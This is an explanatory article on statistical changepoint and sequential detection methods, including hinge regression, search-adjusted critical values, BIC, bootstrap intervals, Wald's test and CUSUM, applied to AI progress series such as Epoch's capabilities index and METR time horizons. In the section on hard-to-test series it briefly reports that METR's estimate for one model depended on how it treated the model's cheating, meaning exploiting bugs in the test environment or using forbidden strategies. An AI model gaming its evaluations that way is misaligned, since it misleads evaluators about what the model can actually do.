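# Changepoint and sequential detection methods for telling real AI trend breaks from noise

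## The AI series being watched and what counts as a trend break

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether and when the process behind a series of measurements has changed. Engineers apply it to machines that may have drifted out of adjustment, epidemiologists to weekly infection counts, and economists to growth rates. People who track AI progress now use it to find out whether that progress has sped up. They work from a few public series, more than one of which seems to bend upwards somewhere in 2024. Whether the bend is real matters for forecasting, because a forecast based on the steep recent part of a curve can differ by years from one based on the whole curve.

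A trend break, or changepoint, is a date when the process that generates a series changes. An odd-looking stretch can also be noise, meaning the process is the same and the latest measurements happened to come out high. Telling a break from noise requires a baseline, which is the trend the series would follow if nothing had changed, and some idea of how far measurements usually stray from it.

### Three kinds of series

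Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, documents how it arrives at each figure. For DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed a good deal, Epoch multiplies six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before some smaller additions. Where a developer reports chip-hours, Epoch multiplies them by chip speed and a guess at how busy the chips were. Estimates for closed models involve more guesswork. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimated the compute for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so that figure is not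 independent evidence of how compute and capability move together.

The second kind is the benchmark index. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score between 0 and 100%, and any one benchmark is informative only for a while: very weak models all score near zero on it and very strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by stitching about 40 benchmarks together. They gave each of some 200 models one number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and assumed that the score follows an S-curve:

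score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half when C = D. Fitting all the scores at once gives a C for every model, even if some of the models were never run on the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version of this method, so each data point on it is an estimate that depends on the scores of many other models.

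The third kind measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one-second decisions to projects of many hours, and timed skilled people on them. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to supply an estimate of their own. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted, for each model,

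probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The number h is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself works, which is usually much less. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, h was 59 minutes, and the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. The fitted curve is symmetric on a log scale, so these two numbers imply a 20% success rate on tasks of nearly four hours. The curve has only two parameters, so the 20% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements.

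Analysts plot compute and horizons on a logarithmic axis because both grow by multiplication. If a quantity doubles at a constant pace, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found a doubling every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. Errors in these series are also multiplicative, so an estimate is more likely to be wrong by a factor of two than by a fixed number of minutes. Analysts fit straight lines to the ECI without taking a logarithm, in points per year, because its S-curve already stretches the ends of the percentage scale. However, the size of a point is a convention, and whether it stays constant along the scale depends on the assumed shape of the S-curve. A series that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, so every claim of a break depends on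 the choice of scale as well as the baseline.

### Level shift, slope change, acceleration, outlier

The simplest baseline is a straight line with noise, y = a + b × t + error, where y is the index or the logarithm of the quantity and t is time. Four departures from it matter here.

A level shift adds a fixed amount to y from some date onwards without changing the growth rate. A slope change alters the growth rate from the break date onwards without a jump in level, so the gap from the old line keeps widening. In a gradual acceleration the slope rises continuously, so there is no break date, but a search for the best date will return one anyway. An outlier is a single stray measurement, after which the series continues as before.

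With few points these are hard to separate. Suppose an evaluator publishes one time horizon every six months, and the first five are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 240 minutes. Doubling every half-year would have put the fifth at 160. The gap of 80 minutes could be any of the four, and they differ only in what they predict next (the numbers are invented and the arithmetic is exact up to rounding):

| Reading of the 240-minute point | Sixth release (minutes) | Seventh release (minutes) |
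|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 320 | 640 |
| Level shift, one jump of 1.5 times | 480 | 960 |
| Slope change, from doubling to tripling | 720 | 2,160 |
| Gradual acceleration, a smooth curve through all five | 664 | 2,160 |

The smooth curve is a quadratic in the logarithms. It gives 10, 19, 39, 89 and 229 minutes for the five published points, all within about 11% of the actual values. If the sixth release came in at 480 minutes, METR's usual error bars, about a factor of two in each direction, would run from 240 to 960 and contain all four predictions. The seventh release would help to distinguish the first two readings from the last two, but not a slope change from a gradual acceleration, whose predictions by then agree to the minute. Epoch, which dates a speed-up in its index to April 2024, says it compared its two-segment line with a single straight line and not with smooth exponential growth.

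### Why these series are hard to test

The first problem is that there is little data. Epoch's analysis of the ECI starts with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but is left with only 17 frontier points. By the dates in Epoch's table, six of the 17 fall before the break in April 2024. Three of those six come from a stretch of under eight weeks around the end of 2021, and the others are from March 2022, March 2023 and February 2024. The estimate of how fast AI was improving before the break therefore rests on very few distinct dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but noted that it had only about a year of earlier data, so the test had little power (the probability of detecting a break that is really there).

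Developers release models on their own schedules, and evaluators add further delays. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that METR measures some models only after a delay and never measures others. A gap in the record may therefore reflect a lack of new models or a busy period at METR.

The width of the error bars also changes along each series. In Epoch's table, Megatron-Turing NLG, a frontier point from January 2022, has an ECI of 110 with an interval from 94 to 127. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 154 with an interval from 152 to 158. METR's time horizons, however, get less certain as models improve. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This happens because METR's suite had few tasks longer than two hours, and once a model solves most of them, the estimate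 depends on a handful of failures.

Some of this error is shared across models, because they all face the same tasks and a batch of unusually easy ones raises every horizon together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single value. Errors that grow with task length can still bias the slope. Most of the longer tasks lack a human baseline, and METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that systematically misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The error bars also leave out some errors. METR (2026) reported in June that its horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

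Most analyses also filter the data before testing. A frontier series keeps only the models that beat every earlier model on the measure, so it is a running maximum. This is reasonable if the question is how good the best system is, but it has side effects that matter when reading these charts.

Keeping only frontier models discards most of the evidence, 132 of 149 models in Epoch's case, and near the boundary the choice is close to arbitrary. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 in November 2025, but it is not a frontier point because GPT-5 Pro had scored 150.33 the month before, even though GPT-5.1's interval runs from 148.8 to 152.0. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also missed the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October, a little under the record.

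It also selects for luck, because a model whose score errs high is more likely to set a record, and that record stands until another model beats it. The luckiest score tends to be higher when more models compete. Epoch's table contains seven models from 2022 and more than fifty from 2025, so the number of models alone could raise the recent frontier somewhat. Early scores have the widest intervals, which could have inflated the early records too, and I would not guess which effect is larger without simulating the whole selection process.

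Finally, the filter makes neighbouring points dependent. A frontier series can never fall, and one inflated record delays the next point and shrinks the step up to it. Textbook tests usually assume that errors in successive observations are independent, and their stated error rates are wrong when that assumption fails. Resampling the full set of models and rebuilding the frontier each time, as Epoch did for its confidence intervals, is a partial remedy.

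### What a test reports

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the baseline still holds. The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this far above the baseline if the null hypothesis is true. If the factor-of-two error bar in the invented series is roughly two standard deviations, one standard deviation is half a doubling. The fifth point lies 0.58 doublings above the line, or 1.17 standard deviations, so with normally distributed noise the p-value is about 0.12. About one point in eight would be that high even if nothing had changed. The p-value is not the probability that nothing changed, which also depends on how plausible a change was beforehand.

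The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the data are if that hypothesis is true, and a likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by another. For the fifth point, a level shift sized to fit the point exactly makes the observation about twice as probable as the baseline does. That is weak evidence, and it overstates the case for a shift because I chose the shift's size after seeing the point.

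When a test is run repeatedly, a false alarm is a declared break where none occurred, and the detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a true break and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Suppose that the baseline of the invented series is known exactly, that growth changes from doubling to tripling per release, and that the rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single new point lies more than a set distance above the baseline. A threshold of one standard deviation catches the change after 1.5 releases on average, but raises a false alarm about every 6 releases when nothing has changed. With two standard deviations, the average delay is 2.1 releases and false alarms come about 44 releases apart. With three, the delay is 2.9 releases and false alarms come about 740 releases apart. The average wait for a false alarm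 when nothing has changed is the rule's average run length (ARL).

As those figures show, caution adds little delay when the change is large and the baseline is known. The delay is much longer for smaller changes. The baseline of an AI series is also uncertain, because it is estimated from the same few points.

### Has it broken, or has it just broken?

Asking whether a series broke is a retrospective question. The analyst tests a complete record once, with data on both sides of the suspected date. Epoch did this for the ECI, using data to the end of 2025, and found that the best score had grown about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Even with some twenty months of later data, the 90% interval for the break date is wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024.

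Detecting whether a trend has just broken is a monitoring problem, and it is harder than finding a past break because there are at most one or two points after the break. The analyst also tests again after every release, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Running a fresh test at the 5% level on each of 17 independent observations would give a 58% chance of at least one. Ho and colleagues tested monitoring on synthetic data and reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. That is encouraging for an early-warning system, but their simulation had one clean breakpoint, and they note that a real acceleration might be more continuous.

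The two questions need different methods, and answering one does not answer the other. Strong evidence that progress sped up in 2024, for example, is little help in judging whether the newest model marks another change.

### Where the measures stand in late 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra predicted, and that it is "just one data point". It therefore raises the same question as the fifth point of the invented series. Epoch had also just changed how it computes the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the switch, which gives better-justified intervals and moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4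 by about one point on average.

The horizon series has reached its measurement ceiling. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its values on a larger task suite, and most new figures fell inside the old intervals. On 20 November it published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

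A separate METR study claims a more recent speed-up inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks in October 2026 about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative.

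The most recent compute figures cover the world's supply of AI chips, not the training of individual models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Growth appears to have slowed further within the period since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant, and Epoch thinks it may be a lull between chip generations.

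## Testing for a break in a record that is already complete

A retrospective test compares two descriptions of the whole record, a single straight line and a line that bends somewhere. The usual form of the bent line is segmented regression, also called hinge regression:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ) + error

The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the date τ and then grows by one per unit of time. The slope is therefore b before τ and b + c afterwards, and the two pieces meet at τ. If the slope change c is zero, only the baseline remains. An extra term that is zero before τ and constant afterwards would add a level shift.

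For any given τ, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. To find τ, analysts fit a, b and c for each date on a list of candidates and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared distances between the points and the fitted line. Most leave out dates close to either end of the record, because a line can pass almost exactly through any one or two points.

The invented series of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 240 minutes is too short to date its break. On a log scale, a hinge at the fourth release fits all five points exactly, but so does a hinge at any later date before the fifth release, with a steeper slope after it. A sixth release at 720 minutes and a seventh at 2,160 would place the hinge at the fourth release.

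### Why searching for the date inflates the evidence

If the analyst knows τ in advance, testing whether c is zero is routine. Dividing the estimate of c by its standard error gives a t statistic, whose square exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in a long series with no change. But an analyst who searches for τ uses the largest squared t statistic over all the candidate dates, which is usually well above a typical one even when there was no change.

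The critical value must be higher when a test searches for the break date. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a table of these values that corrects the one Andrews published in 1993. For one restriction (here, c = 0), the 5% critical value is 8.68 if the search skips the first and last 15% of the record, and 9.71 if it skips only 5% at each end. Without a search, the exact value is 3.84, which the table lists as 3.79 because of simulation error. The 10% critical value with 15% skipped at each end is 7.12, so when there is no break, anyone who searches for the date and then compares the result with 3.84 will declare one much more than 10% of the time. If the date had been known in advance, a result of 8.68 would have a p-value of about 0.003.

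A break date counts as known only if it was chosen independently of the series. Someone who predicted, before seeing any scores, that the first reasoning models would change the slope could use the critical value of 3.84, but not someone who noticed a bend and then found a model release near it.

Andrews's table does not quite suit trend lines, however. Its theory requires explanatory variables to be stationary, meaning that they behave alike throughout the record, but calendar time keeps increasing. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that the standard scaling excludes trends unless the analyst expresses them as a fraction of the sample length. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extends Andrews's statistic to regressions that contain a trend. *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends* (Perron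 and Zhu, 2005) describes how the estimates behave when a slope changes at an unknown date, both for noise whose shocks fade and for noise whose shocks are permanent. Permanent shocks make a series wander, which can look like a change in slope. *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component* (Perron and Yabu, 2005) provides a test for analysts who do not know which kind of noise they have.

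Andrews's critical values are too high for a hinge in a long series. With independent noise and 10% trimming, a standard approximation for the maximum of a smooth random curve puts the 5% critical value at about 6.8, compared with 9.11 in his table. The value is lower because hinges at neighbouring dates fit almost identically, so searching for a hinge amounts to fewer separate attempts than searching for a jump.

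Short series need even higher thresholds, because the noise level must be estimated from the same few points. The practical way to set these thresholds is simulation. The analyst fits a single straight line to the real data, generates many artificial series from that line with similar noise, runs the complete search on each one, and records its largest t. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed. This also works with irregular release dates, and the analyst can build the frontier filter into the simulation.

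### A worked case: is global warming speeding up?

*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to a question much like the one about AI. After the record heat of 2023, many people thought warming had accelerated. A decade earlier, people had debated whether warming had paused, and the statistical evidence for a pause turned out to be poor. The paper used four annual records of global surface temperature through 2023, three starting in 1850 and NASA's in 1880.

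They fitted lines with any number of breaks to each complete record, once with the pieces joined and once with jumps allowed. The noise could be autocorrelated, so that a warm year tends to follow a warm year. The joined fits found one break per record, between 1967 and 1973, and warming in the NASA series rose at its break from 0.004 to 0.020 °C a year. None of the fits found a later break. When they refitted the records with jumps allowed but treated each year's error as independent, they found spurious breaks after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012, because a run of warm years looked like a change of slope. It is also possible to fit too few breaks. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) uses NASA's series to show that a single straight line hides changes in the warming rate.

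They then looked more closely at HadCRUT, the British record, from 1970 to 2023. The most likely break was in 2012, when the warming rate rose 53%, from 0.019 °C a year to 0.029 °C. The t statistic for the change was 1.53. To be significant, it would have had to reach 2.007 if the break date had been known in advance, or 3.108 after a search, a threshold they found by simulating 100,000 series without a break. It fell short of both, so accounting for the search did not change the result. They tested for a change in either direction because testing only for a speed-up when the data seem to show one overstates the evidence. The same applies to AI series.

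### How large a change has to be

A failure to detect a break can mean that there was none or that the test had little chance of finding it. The smallest detectable slope change is the threshold multiplied by the standard error of c. For evenly spaced points with independent noise,

standard error of c ≈ σ × √(3/f) × (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)^(3/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, f is the number of points per year, and T₁ and T₂ are the years before and after the break. HadCRUT's noise of 0.097 °C, with 43 years before the break and 11 after, gives 0.0065, which is the standard error that Beaulieu and colleagues report. Multiplied by 3.108, that makes 0.020 °C a year. Warming after 2012 would therefore have had to run at 0.039 °C a year, 107% faster than before, to count as a detected surge.

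When the stretch after the break is short, the smallest detectable change depends mainly on T₂. Doubling T₂ cuts that change by a factor of up to 2.8, while doubling the number of measurements per year cuts it by a factor of 1.4. For a surge that began in 2010, the researchers calculated that the warming rate would have to rise by 84% to be detectable in 2024, by 58% in 2030 and by 39% in 2040. For a surge that began in 2015, the rate would have to rise by 133% to be detectable in 2024.

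These minimums are somewhat too low for reliable detection. If the true change were exactly the minimum, the estimate would fall below the threshold about half the time, and the test would miss the change. An 80% chance of detection requires a change 0.84 standard errors larger, which raises the 107% to about 137%.

We can apply the same formula to an invented AI series in which an evaluator measures six models a year and the time horizon doubles every 212 days for three years before growth speeds up. The table shows how fast growth would have to become to reach a threshold of 3.1, for noise of half a doubling (METR's usual error bars) and a quarter of a doubling. The example assumes independent errors, but errors in real AI series are not independent.

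| Time since the break | Models measured since | Doubling time needed, noise of half a doubling | Doubling time needed, noise of a quarter of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 65 days | 99 days |
| 1 year | 6 | 107 days | 142 days |
| 2 years | 12 | 143 days | 171 days |
| 3 years | 18 | 157 days | 181 days |

The growth rate would have to roughly double for a break to be detectable after one year. A speed-up of a third would take about three years to detect, or less if the noise were smaller.

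Noise is also the only term in the formula that an analyst can improve without waiting for more data. Beaulieu and colleagues pointed out that accounting for El Niño, the recurring warming of the Pacific, would reduce the unexplained variation and allow earlier detection. For the 2012 break to reach the threshold, the noise would have had to fall by half. In 2026 the climate researchers Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported a significant acceleration. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, Beaulieu had used the same statistical method but had not first removed the natural drivers of temperature. Choosing a steadier measure can also help. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2024 said that satellite and ocean measurements already showed a steady increase in the rate at which the Earth is gaining heat.

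Removing known causes of noise adds assumptions, since the analyst has to estimate how large each effect was. Not everyone accepts the new result. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Live Science (*The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*) that he was less sure about an acceleration, and a discussion on RealClimate (2026), a site where climate scientists write, found only "some evidence for acceleration". I find Foster and Rahmstorf's approach more promising for AI, because much of the scatter in horizon estimates has identifiable causes, such as the choice of tasks or the treatment of cheating, and an evaluator who corrected for them could see a change sooner.

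### More than one break, and what a date costs

A record may contain several breaks, and a test that allows for only one can miss two, for example if growth sped up and then returned to its old rate. In 1998 the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron set out the standard method, which chooses the break dates that minimise the total squared error over all possible divisions of the record. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, but a record of n points has at most n(n + 1)/2 possible segments, or 1,485 for 54 points. A dynamic programming algorithm can therefore fit each segment once and then find the best combination. PELT, the algorithm that Beaulieu and colleagues used, gets the same exact answer faster by discarding dates that can no longer be part of the best solution.

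Adding a break always improves the fit, so a method needs some way to limit the number of breaks. One approach is to keep testing for one more break until the test finds no significant evidence of another. Casini and Perron warn that this can stop too early, and they recommend first testing whether there are any breaks at all, without specifying how many. They also cite a 2017 result that finding breaks one at a time, which works for shifts in an average, fails for linear trends.

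The other approach is a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = −2 ln L + p × ln n

where L is the likelihood of the fitted model, p the number of free parameters and n the number of points. The lowest score wins. (A difference in BIC is a rough substitute for a Bayes factor.) The question is how much a break date should add to p. The usual answer, which both *fastcpd* (2024), a guide to a software package for changepoints, and *Multiple Change Point Analysis* (2016) give, is one. A hinge then costs two parameters, the slope change and the date, and a break with a jump costs three. Beaulieu and colleagues counted this way.

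Others object that a date is not an ordinary parameter, because the likelihood does not change smoothly with it. In 2007, Nancy Zhang and David Siegmund proposed a modified BIC for shifts in an average, with a penalty that depends on where the breaks fall. AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter and is designed for good approximation rather than for finding the right number of breaks. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, found that the AIC penalty for a date should be 6, the same as for three ordinary parameters, if the line jumps there, but only the ordinary 2 if the pieces meet. This gives some support to the conventional practice of counting the date as one parameter when the lines join. Their derivation assumes that the break exists, so it cannot show how often a criterion will find one in an unbroken series.

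In short series, the way BIC counts the break date matters considerably. If the date counts as one parameter, as is usual, BIC prefers a hinge in a series of 17 points, the length of Epoch's frontier series of the ECI, once −2 ln L has fallen by 5.7. The required fall would be 2.8 if the date were not counted and 11.3 if it counted as three parameters. With the usual count, BIC is also less strict than a 5% test. For the 54 temperatures since 1970, BIC requires a fall of 8.0, while the simulated threshold of 3.108 corresponds to a fall of about 9.4. A BIC preference for a break is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds when there are few points.

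BIC nevertheless misses many real changes. Nakajima and Ninomiya simulated 100 points on a flat line that starts to rise halfway and ends two noise standard deviations higher. BIC found no break in 49% of runs. AIC missed the change in only 12%, but it found more than one break in about 10%. With 300 points, BIC was right in 95% of runs and AIC in 83%, and nearly all of AIC's errors were extra breaks.

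### How well the data fix the date

The estimated break date is the point where two fitted lines cross, so its error depends on the uncertainty in each line's height and on how much the slope changes. For evenly spaced points and independent noise, the standard error of the date is roughly 2σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / |c|, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, c is the change in slope, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points before and after the break. With 18 models before the break, 6 after, noise of half a doubling and a slope change of 1.7 doublings a year, the standard error is 0.28 years. The 95% interval would then span about 13 months, even though the growth rate had doubled, and it would be twice as wide if the slope change were half as large.

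That formula is a large-sample approximation, so analysts often use a bootstrap instead. They fit the hinge, draw at random from its residuals (the distances between the points and the line), add these to the fitted line to make an artificial series, and search that series for the break date. They do this a thousand or more times and take the middle 95% of the estimated dates as the interval. If neighbouring errors are correlated, they have to draw runs of consecutive residuals or simulate the correlation, because drawing residuals one at a time destroys it.

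Bootstrap intervals for a break date are often lopsided. The formula for the date divides by the slope change, so rounds with a small slope change give dates far from the centre, and these dates spread furthest on the side where the data are sparse or noisy. All dates within a gap between releases also fit about equally well. Epoch's interval for its break in the ECI reaches 13 months before the April 2024 estimate and only 4 months after it.

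Casini and Perron note that conventional confidence intervals contain the true break date too rarely when the break is small, and that the method with the most accurate coverage sometimes gives an interval that spans the whole sample. A narrow interval is not evidence that a break occurred, because this bootstrap generates each artificial series from a line that already has a bend. It assumes a break and estimates only its date.

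### When the acceleration is smooth

A hinge can also fit well when growth speeds up gradually. Suppose a time horizon's growth rate rises steadily over four years, from one doubling a year to three. The best hinge puts a break at the end of year two, with 1.5 doublings a year before it and 2.5 after. This hinge improves on the fit of a straight line by 94% as much as the true curve does. It never differs from the true curve by more than a sixth of a doubling, which is far less than the usual measurement error. A test that compares only a hinge with a straight line will reject the straight line, and an analyst may then report a break at the end of year two that never happened.

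One check is to change the window. If the analyst repeats the fit after six years of the same smooth growth, the best-fitting hinge moves to the end of year three. A real break stays where it was, apart from estimation error.

A stronger check is to predict data that neither model was fitted to. In the example, the extended hinge and the true curve differ by 0.9 doublings one year after the record ends and by 2.2 doublings after two years (a factor of about 4.5 in the horizon). To use this check on a finished record, the analyst cuts it at an early date, fits the straight line, the hinge and the smooth curve to the earlier part only, and scores their predictions of the next few points. The analyst then moves the cut forward and repeats the procedure, searching for τ again at every cut, because a date chosen with the full record would let the forecast use later data. Extra flexibility always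 improves the fit to the data used for fitting, but it doesn't always improve these predictions.

Forecasts from short records are very uncertain, especially when they extend a curve, so the comparison needs several later points. Beaulieu and colleagues used only one. They refitted their model without 2023 and predicted that year, and the observed temperature was above the 95% prediction interval in all four records. That was strong evidence that 2023 was unusual, but without later years the test could not distinguish a change in the warming rate from a single hot year.

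## Watching for a break as data arrive: sequential tests and CUSUM

Someone who follows an AI index as new models come out cannot wait two years to see which forecast was right. After each release, they have to decide whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. Rerunning an ordinary significance test whenever a new point arrives makes a false alarm more likely with each test, as medical statisticians showed long ago.

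### Why repeated looks end in a false alarm

Doctors want to stop a clinical trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better, so they look at the results while the trial is still running. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Of these, 33 had examined interim results, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock also gave the chance that at least one test at the 5% level comes out significant when the two treatments are equally good:

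| Looks at the accumulating data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would for separate tests on fresh data, because successive looks share most of their data, but it never stops rising. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running sum of random numbers strays from its average, implies that unlimited looks will eventually produce a "significant" result at any fixed threshold. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's remark that this limit is of little practical importance, since being reasonably sure of a three-standard-deviation result would take billions of years of sampling. But at a 5% threshold, which is only about two standard deviations, twenty looks, or five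 years of quarterly releases, already give a one-in-four chance of a false alarm.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Pocock set the threshold at 1.58% per test for five looks and 1.06% for ten. He applied this method to a lymphoma trial with five looks. The p-value at the last look was below 5% but above 1.58%, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

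This correction requires a fixed number of looks, which people running a trial can plan but someone following an AI index cannot. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, instead limit the chance of a false alarm within a moving window, such as any 14 days. As in a retrospective search, they simulate series without a change, then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these series raise an alarm within the window. In their simulations, an unadjusted 5% threshold raised too many false alarms over 14 days. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of days (the Bonferroni correction) was too cautious and missed more real changes, because tests on overlapping data are not independent.

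Another remedy is to monitor a likelihood ratio instead of a p-value. If the analyst fixes the alternative hypothesis before any data arrive and the null hypothesis is true, each new observation multiplies the ratio by a factor that averages 1. The ratio starts at 1 and cannot go negative, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) confirmed this by simulating tosses of a fair coin. The simulation computed the ratio after every toss and stopped when it reached 20, or after 500 tosses. Over 10,000 repetitions, 4.2% ended in a false rejection. When the alternative was re-estimated from the data by maximum likelihood, 22.5% did. The guarantee fails in that case because the analyst chooses the alternative after seeing the data, as when searching for the best break date.

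An analyst who does not know how large the change will be can choose in advance an alternative hypothesis that averages over many sizes. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) does this for a coin, giving equal weight to every possible bias. If the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio is then unlikely ever to become large, but the p-value is certain to fall below any given threshold eventually.

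### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a complete decision procedure of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, which served as a check on production quality during the Second World War. It chooses between two fixed hypotheses. If f₀(x) is the probability (density) of an observation x when nothing has changed and f₁(x) its probability under the alternative, each observation adds

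ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

to a running sum, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for all the data so far. The rule is to accept the alternative when the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α), to accept the null hypothesis when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise to take another observation. Here α is the permitted chance of accepting the alternative when the null is true, and β the permitted chance of the opposite mistake. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the bounds are ln 18 = 2.89 and ln(0.105) = −2.25.

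Any sequence of data that ends the test at the upper bound has a likelihood ratio of at least A, so it is at least A times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to 1 − β under the alternative and α under the null. So 1 − β is at least A × α, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α. Wald used that maximum as the bound. The resulting error rates are approximate because the likelihood ratio usually jumps a little past the bound.

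Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than a fixed-sample test because it stops early when the data are clear. Suppose the observations are normally distributed and the alternative is an upward shift of one standard deviation. For these error rates, a fixed-sample test needs nine observations, while Wald's test needs five or six on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

The test takes longest when the truth lies halfway between the two hypotheses, because the sum then has no tendency to move either way. The sum still reaches one of the bounds eventually, after about ten observations on average in the example above. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests instead that the test could go on forever, and that this may be why few clinical trials have used it.

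The greater difficulty for monitoring is that Wald's test assumes all the observations come from the same hypothesis, whereas in a trend break only the early ones come from the baseline. In the example, each observation before the break lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so the test would probably accept the null hypothesis within a few releases and stop. Removing the lower bound does not help much. After 20 unchanged releases the sum would be about −10, and because each release after the break raises it by only 0.5 on average, it would take about 20 more to return to zero.

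### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It keeps the upper bound but resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. A negative sum only means that the data so far fit the baseline, which has no bearing on whether the baseline will hold tomorrow. Each observation is first expressed as z, its distance above the baseline in standard deviations. The rule is then

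S = max(0, S + z − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

The reference value k comes from Wald's sum. For normal observations and an upward shift of δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of one observation is δ × (z − δ/2). Dividing by δ leaves z − δ/2, so k is half the shift the analyst wants to detect. It is the midpoint between the old average and the new one, and a value above it is more probable if the shift has happened than if it hasn't. The alarm threshold h corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^(δh), which is about 148 for a shift of one standard deviation and h = 5.

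Because of the reset, S always equals the current value of Wald's sum minus its lowest value so far (both divided by δ). This difference measures the strongest evidence for a change over all possible starting dates. The CUSUM therefore searches for the break date automatically, and h has to be high enough to allow for that search.

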